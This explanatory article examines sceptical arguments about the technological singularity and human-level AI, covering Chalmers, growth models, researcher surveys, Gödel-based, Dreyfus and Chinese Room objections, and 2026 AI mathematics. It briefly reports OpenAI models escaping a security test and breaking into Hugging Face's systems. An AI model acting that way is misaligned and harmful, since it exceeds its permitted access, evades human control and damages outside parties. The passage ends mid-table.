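# Scepticism about the technological singularity and about machines that match or surpass human cognition

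## What does the singularity hypothesis claim, and what do sceptics deny?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which machines, rather than people, set the pace of technical progress. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving machines will gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until they disrupt the course of human history. The usual version starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, at their level or above. AI research is one of those tasks, so an AGI could help build a more capable machine, which could do the research better still, and the cycle could repeat. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If each generation builds a better successor faster than the last one did, the result is an intelligence explosion. This would eventually produce superintelligence,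 a machine far beyond the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Every part of the singularity hypothesis has its doubters, but different sceptics usually doubt different parts. One thinks that no computer could have a mind, while another expects human-level machines within ten years and denies only that an intelligence explosion will follow. Evidence that refutes one view may have no bearing on the other.

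### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to technology in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of the modern computer. Ever faster technical change seemed to the two men to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Chalmers (2010) quotes the passage in *The Singularity*, a long philosophical analysis of the idea. Ulam's account concerns technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

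In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do with their mind (a 1932 story by John Campbell had something similar). Since designing machines is one of the things clever people do, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation stops just before that proviso. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) rightly restores it, because without it Good's conclusion seems unconditional.

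The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave "singularity" its present meaning in a 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine and spread the term with a 1993 essay. He stressed that we can no longer foresee events once something smarter than us shapes them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he relied on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress speeds up exponentially.

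All of them gave dates. Good expected his machine by 2000. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, predicted the singularity for 2021. Kurzweil predicted human-level machines by about 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence by about 2045. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, and Yudkowsky has since disowned his. These failed predictions count against the methods used to make them, such as Yudkowsky's extrapolation of hardware trends, more than against Good's mechanism, which doesn't specify a date. In 2010 Chalmers also criticised the reliance on hardware trends, because he thought software was the main bottleneck.

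In 2007, Yudkowsky sorted uses of the word "singularity" into three schools. Kurzweil's is about accelerating change, Vinge's is about an "event horizon" beyond which people cannot predict the future, and Good's is about an intelligence explosion. One can believe in any of these without believing in the other two. Chalmers and most of the academic critics take Good's as the core sense.

Academics mostly ignored the subject at first, which Chalmers regretted. That has changed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, are among the co-authors of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

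### Chalmers's argument, step by step

Chalmers rebuilt Good's reasoning as an explicit argument so that opponents could see which premise they had to deny. He uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

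1. Before long there will be AI, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers has in mind deliberate prevention, a lack of desire to go on, and disasters such as nuclear war. He does not count everything that might stop a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty. If machines are unable to design better machines at all, step 3 is false, and their inability does not count as a defeater.

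Chalmers supports step 1 mainly by appealing to emulation, which means copying how a brain works in software closely enough to reproduce its abilities. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. Step 3 uses Good's idea, which Chalmers later tightens into the proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

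He measures intelligence only by behaviour. This lets him set aside the argument, made by John Searle and Ned Block, that a perfect imitation of a thinker might still lack understanding or a mind. They may be right, but a machine that merely behaves like a superintelligence would change the world just as much.

The timetable is much looser than in popular versions. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, although he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Someone can therefore reject Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 without denying any of the four steps.

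### How fast would the growth have to be?

Much of this debate depends on words like "accelerating" and "exponential", which writers use loosely. Three kinds of growth matter here, and the table shows how long each takes to get from 1 to 1,000.

| Growth | Rule | Example | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds the same amount in each period | one unit a year: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 999 years |
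| Exponential | multiplies by the same factor in each period | doubles every two years: 1, 2, 4, 8 | about 20 years |
| Hyperbolic | each doubling takes less time than the one before | doubles after two years, then one year, then six months | just under 4 years |

The hyperbolic example comes from a thought experiment about speed. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, after which computers become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a "speed explosion" in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave it this compact form in 1996. The curve through these points is S = 4/(4 − t), where S is the speed relative to the start and t is the time in years.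 The curve reaches infinity at a finite date because its growth rate is proportional to the square of its size, whereas exponential growth is proportional only to size.

Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, since a machine could run a mediocre mind a million times faster without making it more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves "singularity" for infinite change in finite time and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He thinks physics probably rules out a singularity in this sense. But today's computers are so far below the physical limits that growth could stop well short of infinity and still transform the world, so physical limits alone are a weak argument for scepticism.

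Linear growth is too slow for the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that exponential growth is an awkward case, because each year adds more than the last but the percentage increase stays the same. It can also be slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. Most advocates have therefore had hyperbolic growth in mind. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

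Thorstad takes the singularity hypothesis to require prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth. That seems fair for the dramatic version, because if each generation improves on the last by at least the same proportion, and in less time, growth is faster than exponential while it lasts. Chalmers's argument requires less. Steady doubling every two years would produce a thousandfold gain in two decades, which fits his "soon after". Refuting hyperbolic growth would therefore refute Bostrom's model but perhaps not Chalmers's conclusion.

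Recent definitions of an intelligence explosion still differ. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, defines it as AI building more advanced AI, faster and better each time, which leads to "exponential growth". However, if successors arrived ever faster, growth would normally be faster than exponential. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) defines a software-driven explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while computing hardware and human labour stay fixed. This definition is more useful for a test because it excludes growth that companies achieve simply by buying more chips and hiring more staff.

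The singularity hypothesis requires growth to continue for long enough, whatever curve it follows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, a few years of hyperbolic growth would be striking evidence about AI, but they would not show that this growth would continue through the several orders of magnitude between human-level machines and superintelligence.

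### Five ways to be a sceptic

The objections fall into five groups, according to the step they reject.

- Minds are not computable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems, that no machine can match a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued that no computer can emulate human thought.
- People cannot build one. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that the mind is a complex system whose behaviour no known mathematics predicts adequately, so that nobody can model it well enough to reproduce it.
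- "More intelligent than us" has no clear meaning. If intelligence is a bundle of unlike abilities, AI+ and AI++ may not name anything. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers refused in a talk to define even AI. Chalmers's paper does offer definitions, but they presuppose a measure that can rank any two systems by intelligence, which is exactly what these critics doubt.
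- Growth will not run away. Thorstad grants human-level AI and the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, and denies that the growth will be fast enough for long enough.
- It will not come soon. This is a claim about dates, and it is compatible with every step of Chalmers's argument.

These positions are partly independent, since someone can accept a later objection and reject all the earlier ones. Chalmers, for example, thinks that minds are machines and that people can in principle build them, and he defends the argument for an intelligence explosion, but in 2010 he did not expect human-level AI within thirty years. Thorstad's position differs from his only on the growth in intelligence. Accepting an earlier objection can, however, commit someone to a later one. If people can never build such a machine, it will not come soon.

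Even the computability objection does not rule out an ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers notes that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism, one that exploits unusual quantum processes. If so, engineers could in principle build an artificial device that exploits the same processes. It would not be a computer in the ordinary sense, but Good's argument does not require the ultraintelligent machine to be one.

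The groups' claims also need different tests. A new model that solves harder problems is evidence against the claim that no machine could do such work, and perhaps against the claim that it will take a century. It is only weak evidence about whether advances in AI will speed up further advances. One would have to measure how much AI speeds up AI research to test that.

### "We are in the singularity"

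Elon Musk wrote on X in January 2026 that this was "the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. In May, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, spoke of "the foothills of the singularity". Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* compares that remark with Altman's more careful essay of June 2025, which described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" but said this is not the same as an AI system that updates its own code completely autonomously.

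In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that, as far as he knows, none of these executives has defined the term. He then tests the claim that the singularity has arrived against several definitions. He says that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off, and that humans have clearly not merged with machines in the way Kurzweil imagined. On Good's definition he finds the claim "laughable", because by his count current AI can do at most two of the ten feats that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet on AGI. He does not rule out superintelligence, but he thinks it unlikely this decade.

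Marcus's answer on control is weaker than his answer on Good, because an off switch helps only if someone notices in time that they need it. Earlier in July, OpenAI models had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marcus objects that a human launched the test and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. Both points count against calling the incident an awakening. But Shivam reports that the intrusion involved about 17,600 separate actions over several days and a foothold outside OpenAI's own systems.

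Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, reject any overall comparison of humans and machines. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports their view that there is "no single ladder" which both are climbing, because AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, the question "has AI passed us?" has no answer. Good's feedback loop might still be possible, however, because it only requires machines that are better than people at designing machines, and a system could excel at AI research while failing at children's puzzles.

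Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and ordinary use doesn't change them. He compares working with such a system to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This limits any single model, but it less clearly limits the explosion, because Good's loop runs from one machine to its successor, and a laboratory can train the successor afresh.

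Most of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Altman's essay fits the accelerating-change sense, while Musk's post is too short to match to any sense. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the recursive sense. He doubted that Altman himself believes we have passed the threshold, since Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The sceptics have the stronger case if the word is used in Good's sense, because no one in the exchange pointed to a machine that surpasses people in all areas and designs its successor without them.

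Confusion over what "singularity" means has continued. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of finance officials in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he meant a loop in which AI speeds up science, and science in turn makes better AI possible. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) instead explained the singularity as AI development that outpaces human control. Under that definition Clark's speech would contradict itself, because he also judged that the technology remains under human control, as TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* reports.

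### What AI researchers think of the explosion

Surveys avoid some of this trouble because they spell the argument out. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a poll in which machine-learning authors judged the explosion argument, and later polls repeated the question. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full wording. Roughly, the argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. Respondents judged how likely this argument is to be broadly correct.

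| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 poll | 2023 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In both 2016 and 2023, 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and about half thought it unlikely. The samples were small, at 232 and 299 answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which also covers a 2022 round, concludes that the median participant did not expect such an acceleration but gave it a substantial probability. In 2023, respondents also estimated how likely AI is to be vastly better than humans two years and thirty years after human-level machines arrive. The median estimates were 10 per cent and 60 per cent. Respondents seem to doubt a sudden explosion more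 than they doubt superintelligence.

Views on dates changed a great deal over the same years. In the 2016 poll, respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the 2023 poll, that date was 2047. It fell again, to 2042, in a fourth round in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). So between 2016 and 2023 researchers became much less sceptical about "soon" but hardly changed their minds about "runaway", as one would expect if the two doubts are separate. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the fourth round replied, and the organisers suspect that it under-represents people at the leading AI companies.

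The polls in the table predate the systems behind the claims of 2026. In October 2026, a poll asked 103 researchers the related question of whether AI can already help to create a better version of itself that continues the process with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2 per cent said this exists already, 21.4 per cent expected it within two years, and 2.9 per cent said never. The sample is small, and those who said yes do not necessarily expect an intelligence explosion, because a machine can improve its successor while each round of improvement takes longer than the last.

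## Could any computer do what a human mind does?

The most sweeping objection to the singularity hypothesis is that thinking is not computation. If that is right, no program could do everything a human mind does, no matter who wrote it or how fast it ran. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised device, now called a Turing machine, that can carry out any step-by-step procedure given enough time and memory. No laptop or AI model can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, so any limit on what Turing machines can compute also applies to laptops and AI models.

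Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, describes AI as an inquiry into how much of cognition is computable. In his terms, a machine simulates a human ability if it produces the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also uses the same method. Landgrebe and Smith think that only emulation could produce AGI, but Rapaport replies that simulation would be enough. Chalmers's argument also requires only the right behaviour. An argument against computable minds therefore counts against the singularity hypothesis only if it shows that computers cannot even simulate what people do.

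### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all explicit enough that a program can check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931 and later slightly strengthened by J. B. Rosser, states that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic is incomplete.

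Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, which allowed him to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system did prove G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because it can verify simple facts about its own proofs. But that is the negation of G, and a consistent system cannot prove both a sentence and its negation. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

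Gödel's second theorem gives a more telling example of an unprovable truth. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

J. R. Lucas turned the first theorem against machines in 1961, and Roger Penrose popularised the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The argument supposes that a computer can match a human mathematician and derives a contradiction:

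1. Suppose that some program can prove everything the mathematician can prove, and nothing else. Its output is then the output of a formal system, F.
2. The mathematician reasons consistently, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its own Gödel sentence, G(F).
4. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
5. So the mathematician can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

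If the argument works, it rules out simulation as well as emulation, because it concerns which theorems a machine can prove, regardless of how it proves them. Most logicians who have studied it think it fails at the claim that the mathematician can see that G(F) is true.

### Can mathematicians know that they are consistent?

G(F) is true only if F is consistent. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove that too. To prove something that F cannot, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to contain everything he could ever prove. In a modern AI model, such a system would be encoded in billions of numbers, and nobody could tell by reading them whether it was consistent.

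Machines can find the unprovable sentence too. Charlesworth (2019) notes in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* that a program can take the description of any such system and print the statement of its consistency. A machine can therefore use Lucas's argument against every machine except itself, and perhaps people have the same limit. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Gödel's theorem shows at most that if I am a machine, I cannot both work out which machine I am and know that it is consistent. This limit on self-knowledge is compatible with being a machine.

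Turing had already questioned whether people are consistent. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he told an audience in 1947. Gödel's theorem restricts only consistent systems, so a program that sometimes guesses and makes mistakes, as mathematicians do, can assert its own Gödel sentence, although its assertion does not guarantee that the sentence is true.

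Penrose replies that he means mathematicians at their best, after they have corrected their slips. But a mathematician's settled convictions can also be inconsistent. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published a system whose axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. In a later version of the argument, from 1994, Penrose assumes that a mathematician is a machine and knows that he is reliable, and derives a contradiction. Chalmers answered in 1995 that the contradiction follows from that self-knowledge alone, so it gives no reason to deny that the mathematician is a machine.

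The logician Solomon Feferman, who corrected several technical errors in Penrose's account, was more sympathetic. He agreed that mathematicians do not find proofs by mechanically working through the consequences of axioms. However, Gödel's theorem concerns only the total of what people can prove, not how they find the proofs.

Gödel claimed less than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either no program can accurately simulate the human mind, or the human mind can never establish some true statements of arithmetic, or both. He favoured the view that minds surpass machines but did not claim to have proved it.

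Charlesworth thinks even this either/or conclusion assumes too much about people, because it requires infallible reasoners who think only by formal rules. In a standard formal system, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, including 0 = 1, but people who contradict themselves can still do arithmetic. He cites experiments on estimating large numbers in which a third of participants were wrong by roughly 30,000 per cent. This is good evidence about actual people, but it is weaker against Penrose's idealised mathematician, for whom Frege is the better counterexample.

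If the Lucas–Penrose argument succeeded, it would show only that people can prove one peculiar kind of sentence that no consistent program can. Nobody has shown that designing better machines, which is all Good's feedback loop requires, ever depends on proving such a sentence.

### Dreyfus on skill and common sense

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus instead started from everyday life when he criticised early AI, first in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, and then in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers at the time wrote knowledge down as explicit facts and rules, assuming that human intelligence works that way underneath.

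Dreyfus argued that common sense cannot take this form. The rule that diners should leave a tip, for example, fails at a self-service counter or in a country where a tip is an insult. Rules for these exceptions will have exceptions of their own, and so on. People avoid this regress because they already grasp what matters in a situation, which Dreyfus attributed to having a body, needs and a life among other people. People also rely less on rules as they gain skill. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor names, while an experienced driver responds to the road and the sound of the engine, and often cannot state any rule.

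The history of AI mostly supports Dreyfus about written rules. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, collected millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge by hand and never came near a person's common sense. The systems that became good at conversation learned from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights so that its outputs fit the examples better, and nobody writes a rule about tipping. The network still follows rules in the sense that every step is arithmetic a Turing machine could perform, but none of those rules is about restaurants. Dreyfus's regress is therefore an objection to writing common sense down, and it doesn't show that a computer cannot acquire it.

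Dreyfus anticipated this reply in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He argued that a network must also generalise from its examples as people do, which would require something like human desires and a human body. This claim is much less absolute, because it allows that a computer in a suitable robot might succeed. It also leaves open how much a machine can learn from text written by people with bodies.

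Chess shows that computers may be able to do something even if they don't do it our way. Dreyfus rightly stressed that chess masters see at once which moves matter, without counting out thousands of alternatives. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by a different method, examining about 200 million positions a second.

Dreyfus's warning about extrapolation has held up better. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop recalls his "first step fallacy": a monkey that climbs a tree gets a little closer to the moon, but climbing trees will never take it there. Success at one task may indeed be weak evidence of success at the next. But the comparison holds only if matching the human mind requires a different kind of progress from what AI has made so far, and that needs a separate argument.

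### The Chinese Room

John Searle made the best-known such argument in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes, copies out the reply the book prescribes and passes it back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since he is doing just what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his terms, syntax (the handling of symbols by their shape) is not enough for semantics (what the symbols mean).

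Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand a word. The critics can say that his head would then hold a second mind, which understands Chinese even though Searle does not. Others would give the computer cameras and arms to connect its words to things, but Searle objected that the cameras would only deliver more symbols. Neither side has found an argument that the other accepts.

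Bishop's case against the singularity uses the Chinese Room, Penrose's argument and his own argument about consciousness, "Dancing with Pixies". One run of a program on one input is a sequence of states. Bishop argues that, with suitable labels, the changing states of any physical object, such as a cup of tea, match that sequence. If running the program were enough for conscious experience, the tea would have experiences too. He finds this absurd and so rejects machine consciousness. A common reply is that the tea does not run the program, because it would not have gone through the right states if the input had been different. Bishop considers only one input to avoid this reply, so the dispute is over whether a system's experience can depend on what it would have done with a different input.

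Bishop infers a "humanity gap" from the three arguments. Machines will keep improving at particular tasks, he says, but they will always lack some broader aspects of the mind, and a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone. He takes the singularity to be the point when machines exceed people at every task, so he concludes that it will never come.

### Why understanding is not the same as capability

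The Chinese Room cannot support that conclusion by itself, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If the questions were about how to build a better AI model instead of about Chinese stories, and the answers were as good as an expert's, the next model would be better whether or not anyone or anything in the room understood them. Searle accepted what he called weak AI, the use of computers as powerful tools for studying and imitating thought. He denied only that a program that imitates thought is thereby a mind. He also thought that the brain is a kind of machine, so he did not rule out an artificial mind with the brain's causal powers.

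Searle's defenders can still argue that a lack of understanding limits what machines can do. One argument is that the perfect room is imaginary, and that real machines without understanding will sooner or later make mistakes that reveal the lack. Bishop points to experiments in which a change too small for people to see made an image-recognition network misclassify a picture. This is a fair point, but it makes the argument one about error rates, which engineers can measure and try to reduce. Bishop's prediction that people working with machines will outperform machines alone can also be tested. In chess, such teams did outplay programs alone for some years, but the best programs now gain little from a human partner.

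The other way is through motivation. In 2014 Searle argued that computers have no beliefs or desires, and that we need not fear that they will decide to harm us. Bishop similarly holds that a robot's apparent goals only reflect its designer's. Braga and Logan go further in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017), where a section heading says that computers lack goals and feelings and "hence cannot act". That doesn't follow if "act" means to bring about changes in the world, since a chess program can win without wanting to. Similarly, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July did the same harm whether or not they felt anything.

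If Searle is right, someone who uploads their mind to a computer, as some followers of Kurzweil hope to do, would leave behind a convincing imitation that is not conscious. But consciousness limits what machines can do only if it contributes something to thinking that no computation can imitate. Penrose believes it does, and his main example is mathematics.

### The AI mathematics of 2026

If hard mathematical problems require insight that is not computable, computers should get stuck on them. In 2026, AI systems produced results on some of the hardest problems, though the evidence for these results varies widely.

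On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. According to the proof, a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in finite time. The proof covers versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language in which a small checking program tests every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean version gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but still makes its own verdict conditional on further scrutiny.

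The proof checker Lean can verify that a formal statement has been proved, but not that the statement says what its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The two-line version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

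This matters for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October, the output of an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Of about 290 results that did, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, and adds that nobody had yet tested the collection systematically. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain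 errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can look for a kind of problem that machines consistently fail to solve.

The best-checked result is also the most famous, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several separately written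 checkers had accepted the proof. By contrast, a new Navier–Stokes paper that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted the same day, which omits the outside force, depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*.

None of this refutes the Lucas–Penrose argument as stated. A theorem with a Lean proof is provable in a fixed formal system. A program that blindly listed every possible Lean proof, shortest first, would eventually reach it, and Penrose never denied that. The Gödel sentence for Lean's own logic is still unprovable in Lean.

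The results do weaken the broader claim that computers lack mathematical insight in any sense that limits their work. Blindly listing possible proofs would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach one of 17 million lines. Something must have guided the search towards promising ideas, and such guidance is a large part of what people mean by insight. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues have serious worries about the rush to formalise mathematics, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) they still call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems".

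The checking is also relevant to whether mathematicians can know that they are consistent. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false one, but that proof assumes set theory. Mathematicians trust set theory because they have used it for a long time without finding a contradiction, and a machine could accept it for the same reason. Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee of correctness.

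A defender of Penrose can still ask whose insight it was. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version he already understood, though he says Claude then "far outpaced me". This collaboration fits Bishop's prediction about people and AI working together. Buckmaster and Alpöge have also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas for its Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI denies. The models also learned from centuries of human mathematics, but human mathematicians learn from their predecessors too. Some readers of the October manuscripts also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked.

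The proofs also cannot show whether the machine understands anything. Alpöge has said that he does not yet fully understand the Riemann proof, and the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Searle could accept every line of the proof and still say that Claude, like the person in his Chinese Room, manipulated symbols without understanding them.

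AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 does little to weaken Dreyfus's argument, because he would have expected computers to do well there. The rules are exact, and a program such as Lean can check whether a model's answer is right. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could prove the Riemann Hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

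## Is the brain too complex to be modelled on a computer?

Someone can reject the arguments of Lucas, Penrose and Searle and still hold that nobody will ever build an AGI. Jobst Landgrebe, a German AI entrepreneur with a background in medicine and biochemistry, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, accept that the brain obeys the ordinary laws of physics. They deny that anyone can turn those laws into a model of the brain good enough to run on a computer. They argue this at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). The second edition (2025) extends the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but leaves its core unchanged.

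### The argument in six steps

1. An AGI must have intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate in software the human neurocognitive system, roughly the brain and nervous system and the thinking they produce.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
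5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith then rule out the singularity too. It would have to start with an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself. They say this AI would at first have to persuade people to help it, which only an AGI could do. Their argument against AGI itself is more serious than this addition, which is weak because AI companies already want more capable models and need no persuading.

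The model must be "synoptic and adequate". In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon (2023) explains this as making predictions that are accurate enough for the task at hand. Partial models are possible. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) give the example of a weather forecast, which partly emulates the weather.

They mean "impossible" strictly. They think faster computers and more data would not help, because the obstacle is mathematical. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say engineers will never build a machine that matches even a crow's general cognitive performance.

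### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith draw their account of complexity largely from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They list seven properties.

| Property | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part and interaction appear | A family, which changes with every birth, marriage and death |
| Element-dependent interactions | What happens between two parts depends on what kind of parts they are, and their roles can change | An office, where the same remark has different effects from a boss and from a trainee |
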